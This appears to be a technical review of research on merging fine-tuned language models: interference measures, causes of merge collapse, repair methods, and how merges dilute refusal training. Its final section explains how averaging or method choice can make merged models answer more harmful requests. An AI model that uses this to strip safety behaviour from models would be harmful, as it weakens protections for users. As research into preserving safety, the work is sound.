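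They had predicted that ChatML would also remove the difference. It did not, which shows that chat formatting alone is not enough and suggests that removing the difference depends on whether the adapters were trained on the template.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the fall to the denominator of R. The Alpaca template raised the total movement about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction stayed about the same or grew. This is probably because the adapters change the model most on the kind of prompt they trained on. A hypothetical example with these two denominators shows how the difference between pairs can almost disappear even though neither interaction changes:

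| Format | Pair | Interaction | Total movement | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | Code + safety | 0.0020 | 0.025 | 8.0% |
| No template | Code + maths | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 2.0% |
| Training template | Code + safety | 0.0020 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| Training template | Code + maths | 0.0005 | 0.32 | 0.2% |

The difference in R falls from 6.0 points to about 0.5, although the interaction for code and safety is still four times as large.

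In further tests, Zhu used the Alpaca template and two other instruction templates. All three raised the total movement, by 11 to 35 times, and lowered R in all 18 conditions. A prefix of the same length with no instruction raised both the interaction and the movement, but R did not change consistently. The template's length alone therefore does not explain the drop in R.

The researchers conclude that testing in the training template can make a merge look free of interference when it is not. This is true of the absolute size of the interaction, but it does not make the higher ratio correct. If the extra movement in the template is the model applying the skills it learned, the interaction is a small disturbance to a large and useful change. The ratio for unformatted prompts is more relevant if users will type requests without the template. Reporting the interaction and the movement separately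 for each format would avoid having to choose between the ratios.

Even in the training template, R stays low only when few deltas are merged. At coefficient 1, Zhu measured an R of 0.3% with two deltas, 20% with four and 82% with six.

### What the ratio does not measure

R describes only the first token of an answer. Zhu and colleagues also measured the interaction at each token of written reference answers. There, R was higher for code and safety than for code and maths, by 3.7 points on public coding prompts and 1.9 points on public maths prompts. The lack of a difference on maths prompts is therefore specific to the first token. In a related test, they let the merged models write 48 tokens and found that the interaction was largest at the first token, then fell to between a fifth and a thirty-fifth of its initial size.

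A difference in token probabilities need not change whether an answer is correct, so the researchers had the models write programs and computed a cross-term for the share that passed their tests. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the cross-term was 4.1 points larger in size for code and safety than for code and maths, but the 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 12.6. On MBPP+, a set of 378 problems, the two cross-terms were almost the same size. These results are compatible with either no effect or a moderate effect on whether the code works.

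R is also unsigned, so a merge that starts its answers better than the additive prediction gets the same score as one that starts them worse, if both are equally far from the prediction. A high R is therefore not evidence that a merge has failed. In Zhu's experiments, removing the interaction did not repair merges that had collapsed.

The researchers never tested whether the safety adapter made the model refuse harmful requests, which is the most important omission for safety behaviour. The adapter is named for its training data, which came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers to risky questions. The researchers also did not test whether the merged model refused fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. The interaction between code and safety could reduce refusals, increase them, or leave them unchanged while altering the opening words of ordinary answers.

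Finding out would require the refusal rates of the base, each delta alone and the merge, on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Angles and overlap as predictors

Measuring an interaction requires building and running the merged model, so it would be useful to predict interactions from the deltas alone. The angle between the deltas is the obvious candidate for a predictor. *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024) treats a lower cosine similarity between deltas as crucial for reducing interference, and its method makes them more nearly orthogonal.

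The angle between two deltas may not be enough to measure their interaction. A merge at full strength, θ_base + τ_a + τ_b, differs from the specialist for task a by exactly τ_b. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) uses this to show that its measure of damage to task a depends on τ_b and on the curvature of that task's loss, but not on the angle between τ_a and τ_b. The angle does matter when one averages the two specialists, because the average differs from the specialist for task a by ½(τ_b − τ_a), which is shorter when the deltas point in similar directions.

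The angle also matters more when there are many deltas, because it affects how far the merge moves the weights. The sum of eight deltas of length 1 has length 2.8 if they are all at right angles, but 6 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. This may be why published results differ. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one experiment in which raising the cosine between deltas, without changing how well each worked alone, ruined the merge. It also describes another study that found only a weak correlation between the cosine and the gain from merging.

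*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angle between weight changes predicts how well a merged language model performs. The researchers trained adapters for different subjects on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and merged two or three at a time. One method averaged the weight changes directly, and the other averaged their directions and lengths separately. The two methods performed almost identically on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and angles predicted performance only weakly. The researchers suggest that interference instead arises in the nonlinear processing that the adapters share.

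The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly and the merged Mistral models about 1.2%, although three of the separate Llama adapters averaged 12.4%. Scores this close to zero leave almost no variation for an angle to predict. The comparison of methods also provides little evidence about angles, because when the deltas have equal norms, both methods produce a merged delta with the same direction, whatever the angle between the originals.

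Measurements of R give somewhat better evidence. For pairs that Zhu and colleagues had not used for calibration, the correlation between the cosine and the interaction ratio was only 0.25. In the 1.5B model, the average cosine was only 0.018 higher for deltas from two runs of the same task than for deltas from different tasks. Yet R was far higher for two code deltas than for a code delta paired with a maths delta.

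Subspace overlap, which Ponkshe and colleagues also used to compare deltas, may reveal similarities that the cosine misses. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026), deltas for eight image tasks had an average cosine of 0.083 but an average subspace overlap of 0.179, about ten times the value expected by chance. The deltas for textures and scenes had almost the same cosine as those for satellite images and cars (0.078 versus 0.068) but more overlap (0.206 versus 0.144). Overlap therefore contains information that the cosine doesn't, but these figures don't show that it predicts interference. Zhu and colleagues used layer-by-layer overlap and other summaries of the weights and data, but could not predict how unseen pairs would interact.

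Gradients seem more useful than distances and angles between deltas, because they depend on how the model responds to its inputs. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) compares 28 measurements for predicting whether a merge will succeed. Gradient measurements were indispensable, and subspace measurements added some information. Beyond these, distances and angles contributed little.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, compared the two approaches on CLIP image classifiers. They took a specialist for one task, added 40% of another task's delta and measured the drop in accuracy on the first task. Over 30 such combinations, the drop correlated at 0.12 with the cosine between the deltas and at 0.75 with a forecast that multiplies the added delta by the Jacobian of the specialist's outputs. One weakness of the cosine is that it is the same whichever delta is added, whereas adding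 the house-number delta to the satellite specialist may do more damage than adding the satellite delta to the house-number specialist.

The forecast works only if one computes the Jacobian at the specialist's weights. When the added delta had a coefficient of 0.2, this forecast had an average cosine of 0.95 with the actual change in the logits, compared with 0.12 for the forecast from the base model's Jacobian. To first order, the base model's Jacobian gives the added delta's main effect, and the difference between the two forecasts is the cross-term. Hidekel and Raviv found that fine-tuning rotated the predicted changes but hardly altered their length. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.12 differ by about 1.3 times that length, so in these classifiers the cross-term was larger than the main effect on the other task's images.

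Forecasts from the base model kept some of their accuracy in small trials with language-model adapters, so cross-terms may be less dominant there. Even the better forecast is a local approximation, and its cosine with the actual change fell to 0.72 for a full merge of six image tasks by plain addition. Using the Jacobian at two points on the path to the merge raised the cosine to 0.98.

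## Why merges collapse, and what the repairs do

Most merged models are somewhat less accurate than the specialists they combine, but a few fail at almost everything. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* describes a merge of a maths specialist and a code specialist, both built from Qwen2.5-7B. Each specialist solved more than 80% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. The merged model solved 22%, and it solved none when the researchers doubled the merge coefficient.

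Researchers have proposed several causes for such a collapse:

- Opposite signs: one delta raises a weight that another lowers, so the changes cancel.
- Overlapping directions: two deltas use the same input or output patterns of a weight table for different purposes.
- Unequal norms: a long delta overwhelms a short one.
- Unsuitable specialists: a specialist has trained so hard that it is far from the base, or it is so unsure of its answers that a small disturbance changes them.
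- Too many deltas: the side effects of each one accumulate.
- Large separate displacements: each delta shifts the model's activations, and the shifts add up to something harmful even if the deltas don't interact.

The best-known alternatives to plain addition mostly target the first two.

### TIES, DARE and singular-vector methods

Take two deltas that each change four weights, τ_a = (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1) and τ_b = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5). TIES merges them in three steps:

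1. Trim each delta to its largest entries. Keeping half of them gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (−0.3, 0, 0, 0.5).
2. Elect a sign for each weight, and remove the entries that disagree with it. At the first weight, 0.6 outweighs −0.3, so the sign is positive and τ_b loses its entry.
3. Average the entries that remain at each weight. Only one entry remains at the first, second and fourth weights, so the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.5).

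DARE, the optional step in RESTA, instead drops entries at random and scales up the rest. With a drop rate of one half, it doubles the remaining entries. If it keeps the first and last entries of τ_a and the second and last of τ_b, the deltas become (1.2, 0, 0, −0.2) and (0, 0.2, 0, 1.0).

| Method | Merged delta | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.15, 0.25, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.37 |
| TIES | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.5) | 0.88 |
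| Average after DARE | (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.4) | 0.73 |

Both methods change the length of the merged delta as well as its pattern, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result. DARE preserves the average change, but it multiplies a delta's expected squared norm by 1/(1 − p), where p is the drop rate. At the common rate of 90%, the delta becomes about 3.2 times as long. In the merge of maths and code, DARE's merged delta was 2.85 times as long as the plain average. TIES can shorten a delta, and in the same merge its delta was 20% shorter than the plain average.

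Singular-vector methods work on the rank-1 changes that make up each table's delta. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest changes from each task, adjusts their patterns so that different tasks' directions are at right angles, and adds them together. Iso-C sets all the singular values of the combined delta to their mean, so that no direction dominates. Subspace Boosting raises only the weaker singular values, up to a threshold.

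### Six methods on four language models

Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers and small language models. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, tested whether the benefits carry over to larger language models. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They merged random subsets of 2 to 12 versions and evaluated the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

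Besides the methods above, they tested Model Stock, which mixes the average of the specialists with the base model and leans further towards the base when the deltas disagree. Each cell shows how often the merge beat the base model, followed by the mean change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | 2 versions merged | 6 versions merged | 12 versions merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
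| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 82%, +0.09 | 100%, +0.13 |
| TIES | 31%, −0.63 | 5%, −2.67 | 0%, −4.32 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 63%, −0.37 | 100%, +1.07 |

Plain task arithmetic was the only method that reliably produced noticeable gains. Subspace Boosting gained about as much with 12 versions but did badly with few, and Model Stock stayed close to the base. The gains from task arithmetic are small, but they are more impressive given that only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat the base on their own. For three of the four models, merging four or more versions also beat the best single version on average.

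The benchmarks measure general ability, so the study does not show whether a merged model keeps what each specialist was trained to do. A merge that discarded every specialist's skill and returned the base model would appear to do no damage on these benchmarks.

Merges by task arithmetic and Model Stock stayed close to the base model's weights, while those by TIES, TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved much further away. Hitit and colleagues found that greater distance went with worse performance. They suggest that the methods that move the weights furthest push the model out of the region of weight space where it still works.

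Part of this difference must come from the coefficients rather than the methods. Iso-C starts from the same combined delta as task arithmetic and replaces its singular values with their average, which cannot lengthen the delta. Values of 6, 2 and 1, for example, become 3, 3 and 3, and the sum of their squares falls from 41 to 27. Yet Iso-C's merges were further from the base, so the researchers must have applied the two methods at different scales. Their formula for task arithmetic adds the deltas in full, but they also write that it "effectively averages" them, which better fits how close its merges were to the base. The study therefore shows that averaging is a safe default, but not that TIES or Iso-C would still do worse at the same distance from the base.

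### Opposite signs, shared weights and the number of deltas

Any two unrelated deltas disagree in sign at about half of their weights, so sign conflict is common even in merges that work. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* measures how much of the variation between deltas came from opposite signs. The share was highest, at 72%, in a merge of eight specialists that scored 68.0% on average, almost the same as the base model's 68.1%. It was 1.3% in a merge of Qwen's code model with its instruction-tuned version, and that merge's score fell to 39.3%. Across the paper's 22 merges, more sign conflict was associated with a lower risk of collapse.

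Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, suggest that a merge's outcome depends on whether both deltas make large changes to the same weights, whatever the signs. They trained language models on maths, science and code, and compared each merge with a model trained only on the subject being tested. Merging code and maths helped both subjects. Merging maths and science hurt both under averaging, TIES, DARE and AdaMerging, which tunes the coefficients on data.

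The researchers compared the pairs by computing a coupling for each weight, 2|ab|/(a² + b²), where a and b are the two changes to that weight. Two changes of 0.4 give a coupling of 1, while changes of 0.4 and 0.04 give about 0.2. For code and maths, most weights had a coupling near 0. Many more weights had a high coupling for maths and science.

Averaging halves each specialist's delta, which disturbs the specialist even at weights the other delta leaves alone. Where both deltas change the same weights, the added half of the other delta disturbs it further. This mechanism is plausible, but a contrast between two pairs is weak evidence for it. Training one model on maths and science data together also hurt both subjects, so the damage may come from a conflict between the tasks rather than from the averaging.

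Their remedy is to train each specialist before the merge so that its loss stays low when its weights move a little, allowing more movement in the weights that change most early in training. Merged models then beat the single-subject models by more than four points on average.

The number of deltas also seems to matter mainly because it changes how far the merge moves the weights. Averaging 12 deltas helped the models that Hitit and colleagues tested. If the deltas have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the average of 12 is only 0.29 times as long as one of them. Six such deltas added at coefficient 1.5 move the weights 3.7 times as far as one delta at full strength. Zhu merged six adapters at that coefficient in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the score on coding problems fell from about 0.91 for a single adapter to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three training runs. Even in Zhu's tests, the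 damage did not rise steadily with the number of adapters.

### Unequal norms, low confidence and harder training

Yoshida and colleagues tested the effect of unequal norms by raising the learning rate for one of eight CLIP specialists, which gave it a much longer delta than the others. In a separate experiment, they trained all eight specialists with label smoothing, which teaches a model to assign some probability to wrong answers.

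They also tried to repair the specialists before merging, using a method called DisTaC. For a long delta, they shrink it, then train the shrunken model to imitate the original specialist on unlabelled images. For uncertain specialists, they set up the same kind of imitation so that the new model becomes more confident than the old one. The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a share of the specialists' accuracy, for the smaller of their two CLIP models:

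| Specialists | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| One with a long delta | 71.8% | 66.4% |
| One with a long delta, after repair | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| All with low confidence | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| All with low confidence, after repair | 72.2% | 77.9% |

They explain the effect of a long delta by its angle to the merge. If two deltas are at right angles and one is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the long delta and only 0.16 with the short one. But the sum still contains the short delta in full, so the short delta's first-order effect is unchanged. The harm must come from the long delta's effect on the short delta's task, or from lowering a shared coefficient to suit the long delta. The harm is probably greater with TIES because larger entries are more likely to determine the elected sign.

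Merging can easily change the answers of a specialist with low confidence. If the right answer leads by 8 in the logits, a shift of 3 from the other deltas doesn't change the model's choice, but the same shift would overturn a lead of 1. Yoshida and colleagues therefore recommend making specialists overconfident before merging, then correcting the merged model's confidence afterwards. A language model that refuses some requests by a narrow margin might be vulnerable in the same way, but their experiments covered only image classification.

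Language models provide more direct evidence that harder training can make a specialist worse for merging even as it gets better at its own task. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. The learning rate was then raised fivefold and training continued for up to another billion tokens. Both specialists became better at predicting text in their own field, but their merge now scored 20.3 points below the base model. The higher learning rate may matter more than the amount of training, because the paper extrapolates that reaching the range where merges risk collapsing would have taken at least 7.5 billion tokens at the original rate.

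### Erasing the cross-term

All these causes could damage a merge either through an interaction between the deltas or through their separate effects. Zhu tested the first possibility by removing the interaction from the model's activations while it ran. For a merge of two deltas, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the same prompt through the base model, the model with delta a, the model with delta b and the merged model.
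2. At layer ℓ, compute the cross-term from the four sets of activations: I_ℓ = h_merged − h_a − h_b + h_base.
3. Subtract I_ℓ from the merged model's activations, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

If an activation is 1 in the base model, 3 with the first delta, 2 with the second and 5 in the merge, the cross-term is 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1. Erasing it gives 4, the base value plus the separate shifts of 2 and 1.

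Zhu first applied this to merges that had not collapsed. Each layer mostly passed on the cross-term it received, slightly amplified, and added less of its own. When Zhu erased the cross-term at layer 3 or 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it grew back to at least 99% of its original length by the end of the network, in almost the same direction. The later layers still contained both deltas and could rebuild the interaction from the deltas' separate shifts. Erasing it at layer 25 of 28 left fewer layers to rebuild it and removed 56% of the interaction measured at the output for code and safety.

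The direction of the change was essential, since changes of the same length in random or otherwise wrong directions increased the interaction instead. This shows that the erasure removed something specific, which makes its failure to repair a collapse more informative.

In the collapsed merge of six adapters, erasing the whole cross-term at the last layer left the coding score exactly the same in all three training runs. Erasing it at earlier layers did not repair the merge either. Zhu also tested erasure on a second kind of collapse, caused by merging three adapters at a high coefficient in Qwen2.5-7B, and recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Erasing the cross-term at every position in the text also failed. None of the repairs met the success criteria Zhu had set before running these experiments.

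Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the separate displacements and that the cross-term only accompanies it. Removing the cross-term leaves activations equal to the base activations plus the shift each delta produces on its own, and the model still fails.

Shifts that are tolerable one at a time can together break a model even if they don't interact. Suppose the right answer to a question leads the next best by 4 in the logits, and each of six deltas reduces that lead by 1. The model still answers correctly with any one delta, but with all six the lead is −2 and it answers wrongly. As with refusal rates, effects that add in the logits can still leave a large cross-term in the score. Zhu's result therefore concerns interactions in the activations and does not show that the deltas' effects on the behaviour users see are additive.

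The evidence also has several practical limits:

- All the deltas are rank-16 adapters. Zhu tested the erasure on three models, but tested it on collapsed merges only in the two Qwen models.
- There were three training runs for each experiment. In the larger model, performance had to fall by 25% to count as a collapse. It fell by 30.2% in one run, but by only 24.7% and 23.2% in the others.
- In the smaller model, the base scored 0.958 on the coding problems, higher than the code specialist. The test can therefore detect a collapse but not whether a merge has kept the specialist's skill.

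Another difficulty is that no experiment removed the separate displacements while keeping the cross-term. Lowering the coefficient restores the model but shrinks both.

### Predicting a collapse before merging

The October 2026 paper on predicting collapse starts from how much the deltas vary at each weight. In the four-weight example, the first weight changes by 0.6 in one delta and −0.3 in the other. The mean of the squares is (0.36 + 0.09)/2 = 0.225, and the square of the mean is 0.15² = 0.0225. The difference, 0.2025, is the variance, which the paper calls interference. The coherence ratio is the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares, here 0.1. At the third weight, both deltas are 0.1, so the variance is 0 and the ratio is 1.

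To estimate how much a merge will disturb the base model, they calculate a score:

score = c √(Ī/K)

Here Ī is the average variance, K is the number of deltas and c is the coefficient applied to their average. The method first shrinks the longer deltas to the length of the shortest. The formula assumes that the deltas share a useful signal and that everything else in them is independent noise.

Of their 22 merges, seven collapsed and 15 were harmless, with nothing in between. A threshold on the score flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the harmless merges. They had predicted 14 of the outcomes in advance and got 12 right. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been right nine times, so the score helped, but it missed two of the five collapses among those 14.

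All four public merges that the score flagged contain Qwen's code model. The researchers also screened 28 public pairs without a code specialist, and none came near the threshold. The score may therefore mostly detect one unusually distant specialist. The best evidence that it does more is the pair trained on Japanese and biomedical text, for which the researchers correctly predicted both the harmless merge and the later collapse.

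Their repair, PRISM, uses the same variance. It averages the deltas, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any entry already within that amount of zero to zero. With an amount of 0.18, the average (0.15, 0.25, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.07, 0, 0.02). In real models, the amount is about six times the square root of the layer's variance, which would set almost every entry to zero, so a separate rule keeps the top 0.1% of entries in each table.

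| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and code | Length relative to plain average | Mean of six tests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 68.0% | 62.8% |
| Plain average | 1 | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| PRISM | 0.022 | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| Plain average, shrunk uniformly | 0.022 | 68.1% | 62.2% |

PRISM prevents the collapse mainly by undoing the merge. It shortens the merged delta by almost 98%, and shrinking every entry equally works just as well on the six tests. PRISM solves about five more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the base model, so it may keep a little of the code specialist's skill. But on MATH-500, a harder maths test, it scored 30.2%, compared with the maths specialist's 53.6%.

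The researchers recommend PRISM only for merges above the threshold, because plain averaging can improve harmless merges. For example, averaging two Llama specialists raised the mean from 59.3% to 62.6%. PRISM also switches off when opposite signs account for little of the variance, so it did not repair the two collapses that the score had missed.

### Incompatible representations

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, argue that a merge fails when its specialist models represent the same inputs too differently. They merged specialists in groups of eight, using up to five methods. Of 25 random groups built from Mistral-7B, about two-thirds contained a task that lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one kept every task's loss within 10%.

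The same tasks tended to fail under every merging method. With plain averaging, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.5% on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy on WNLI, a two-choice test about what pronouns refer to, fell from 78.9% to 19.7%.

A score that far below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that the model reversed its answers or wrote something the test could not count. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, all five methods scored exactly 63.2%, so the merged models may have given the same answer to every question. Such a collapse could come from a change in how a model words or chooses its answers, without much loss of knowledge.

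Cao and colleagues measured compatibility by giving pairs of specialists the same inputs and computing the distance between their last-layer activations. Across all 28 pairs of the eight tasks in Qwen2.5-3B, this distance was significantly related to the loss from merging for four of the five methods (p ≤ 0.006). Sign conflict, cosine similarity and two measures based on magnitude were not significantly related to it for any method. With only 28 pairs, these results do not rule out a moderate relationship.

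Their theorem explains why distance could matter. If two specialists have activations a distance Δ apart, no merged state can be closer than Δ/2 to both. But the theorem assumes that every average of the specialists has a low training loss, which is close to assuming that no collapse occurs. It also does not limit how well a merge can perform the specialists' tasks, only how closely it can reproduce their activations.

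They also used their measure to improve a group in which one task had lost 70.8% of its performance. Replacing that task with more compatible ones reduced the worst loss to 17.8% and 19.1%. Removing the failed task would probably have helped anyway, so swapping tasks before the first merge would have been a better test.

The distance between two specialists' activations may partly reflect how far each specialist has moved from the base. WNLI's activations were far from those of all seven other specialists, as one would expect if its delta caused an unusually large shift. If so, the finding would support Zhu's account of separate displacements rather than a conflict between particular tasks.

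### Where the accounts conflict

Hitit and colleagues found TIES harmful and plain task arithmetic safe, but Zhu found the opposite in merges that had collapsed. Zhu also tested trimming alone, without the sign election:

| Method | Coding score, Qwen 1.5B | Distance from specialists' activations, Qwen 1.5B | Maths score, Qwen 7B | Coding score, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 26.7 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
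| Trimming alone | 0.73 | 31.2 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 38.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 44.7 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Differences in the coefficients can explain much of the disagreement. Zhu added the deltas at 1.5 or 2 times their full strength, so a method that removes entries also removes some of the excess. Task arithmetic in Hitit and colleagues' work was already close to an average, so it had little excess to remove. Trimming alone gave most of the benefit of TIES in the smaller model, so sign election may contribute little.

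Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice of merging method hardly matters, because a statistical test found a strong effect of task (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) and none of method (p = 0.575). This is hard to accept in general, because their own average results for Llama-3.1-8B show that plain averaging lost 22% of the specialists' performance and DARE lost 66%.

They also conclude that conflicts in the weights predict little, although the variance of the deltas predicted most of the collapses in the October study. The two results may be compatible, because doubling the length of both deltas quadruples the variance but doesn't change any of the four weight measures that Cao and colleagues used. The variance could therefore be predictive because it depends on the length of the deltas.

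The October study's own comparisons also support this. The average squared size of the deltas and the squared size of their average each separated collapsed merges from harmless ones almost as well as the variance did. Both grow with the length of the deltas, and neither measures disagreement alone.

Its most revealing failure is the merge of Qwen's code model with its instruction-tuned version. The two deltas were so similar that the score was only a tenth of the threshold, yet the merged model's accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the base. Disagreement between the deltas is unlikely to explain the drop. The merge was roughly one delta at half strength, and the same delta at full strength gives a working code model. The model may work at both ends of the path from the base to the specialist but fail in the middle, which would be a nonlinear main effect of a single delta. The drop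 could also come from the merging procedure, because by default the researchers merged only the MLP weights and left the attention weights at their base values. Applying the code delta alone at half strength, with and without its attention weights, would distinguish the two explanations.

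## How a merge loses safety while keeping skills

A merged model can solve maths problems and write working code, yet comply with requests that one of its parent models refuses. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe.

The most obvious cause is a misaligned parent, because its delta adds a willingness to answer harmful requests along with its skill. But a merge can also lose safety when every specialist had harmless training. Averaging shrinks the safety delta, and a skill delta may shift the activations that refusals depend on. To tell these two causes apart, a developer can first apply the safety delta alone, at the coefficient it has in the merge. If the model already fails to refuse, the shrinking is enough to explain the loss. If refusals disappear only after the developer adds a skill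 delta, that delta contributes to the loss.

### Diluting the safety delta

Suppose four models start from the same pre-trained model, and only one has learned to refuse harmful requests. Averaging their weights multiplies each model's change from the starting weights by ¼, so a quarter of the safety change remains if the other three changes don't affect refusals.

The behaviour can shrink by much more than that. Suppose the raw model's logit for refusing a harmful request is −4, and the safety delta adds 8. The safety specialist then has a logit of 4 and refuses 98% of the time. A quarter of the delta adds only 2, which leaves the logit at −2 and the refusal rate at 12%. Suppose also that the raw model solves a certain maths problem half the time (a logit of 0), and that a maths delta adds 8.

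| Models averaged | Share of each delta that remains | Refusal rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each specialist alone) | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 21% | 94% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 12% | 88% |

The merge shrinks the maths and refusal deltas equally, and the two don't interact. The merged model can still solve the maths problem because the raw model was already close to solving it. Refusal is lost because it needs more than half of its delta to become the more likely response. Adding all four deltas in full would avoid this, but it would also move the weights further and risk a collapse.

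Dilution also depends on the base model from which the deltas are measured. If all four specialists come from an aligned chat model and still refuse harmful requests, the safety change is part of the base and averaging the deltas doesn't shrink it.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured dilution by mixing the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their raw versions in varying proportions. As the share of raw weights grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the raw models' level. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed almost flat (between 60% and 62% for Qwen), so the mixtures lost safety but kept their knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the raw model, which anyone can already download. This assumes that no mixture is less safe than both the chat and raw models, and a developer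 who expects the chat model's safety may still get a less safe model.

In Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, the two merged skills both concern safety. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, to refuse jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. They trained another to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm. The table shows the results when both copies trained on about 9,000 examples:

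| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Refusal specialist | 77.0% | 69.1% | 0.4% |
| Grading specialist | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of the two | 58.8% | 81.9% | 10.5% |
| DARE combined with TIES | 29.2% | 92.4% | 20.0% |

Averaging kept about 62% of the gain in refusals, while DARE with TIES lost almost all of it. Grading accuracy fell sharply under both methods. Guessing among four levels would score 25%, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade in the expected form. This requirement is another threshold, because an answer in the wrong form scores zero even if the model has recognised the harm.

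When the refusal specialist instead trained on nearly 262,000 examples, its delta was four to five times as long as the grading delta in every layer. The model made by averaging the two deltas refused 81.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 88.0% for the specialist, but graded only 12.7% of requests correctly. Testing refusals alone would not have revealed the damage to grading.

The two deltas were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011), and Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of grading mainly to the deltas' unequal lengths. That explanation fits TIES and DARE better than plain averaging, where grading did no better with a smaller refusal delta. Averaging halves the grading delta, which may be enough to destroy the skill. Applying the grading delta alone at half strength would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

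### Merging a chat model with a specialist

Developers more often merge a chat model with a specialist in maths or code. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often such merges answered harmful requests from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. LED is their own method. For the Llama models, the task score is the share of MBPP programming problems solved, and for the Mistral models it is accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems.

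| Model or merge | HarmBench requests answered | SORRY-Bench requests answered | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, chat model | 21.5% | 18.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, code specialist | 61.3% | 90.4% | 33.6% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 38.0% | 31.1% | 37.8% |
| Merged by Breadcrumbs | 39.5% | 36.9% | 53.4% |
| Merged by TIES | 45.0% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| Merged by LED | 14.8% | 10.2% | 47.2% |
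| Mistral 7B, chat model | 54.8% | 53.1% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B, maths specialist | 46.0% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 55.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Merged by Breadcrumbs | 63.8% | 70.9% | 64.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 62.0% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Merged by LED | 16.0% | 24.2% | 50.3% |

Breadcrumbs, which drops the largest and smallest entries of each delta, produced a Llama merge that solved more programming problems than the code specialist. The merge also answered almost twice as many HarmBench requests as the chat model. A developer who tested only programming would have seen an improvement. Part of that improvement may be due to format, since the chat model scored 1%, which suggests that the test could not run its answers.

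The Llama merges made with task arithmetic, Breadcrumbs and TIES were less safe than the chat model but safer than the code specialist. The specialist's willingness to answer could explain this. Merging could also have diluted the chat model's safety training, which is part of the difference between its weights and those of the base Llama-3 model.

With Mistral, the same three methods produced merges that answered more HarmBench requests than either parent, which is harder to explain. The same happened with a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model and a code specialist, which answered 28.3% and 15.5%. Their merge by task arithmetic answered 37.0%, and it also solved more MBPP problems than either parent. The extra harm may come from the merging coefficients rather than from an interaction. To first order, averaging two models puts the refusal logit for each request halfway between the parents'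 logits, so the merge should not be less safe than both. But Ma and colleagues searched for the best coefficients instead of always averaging. Coefficients that sum to less than 1 pull the merge towards the raw model, and a sum greater than 1 pushes it past the average.

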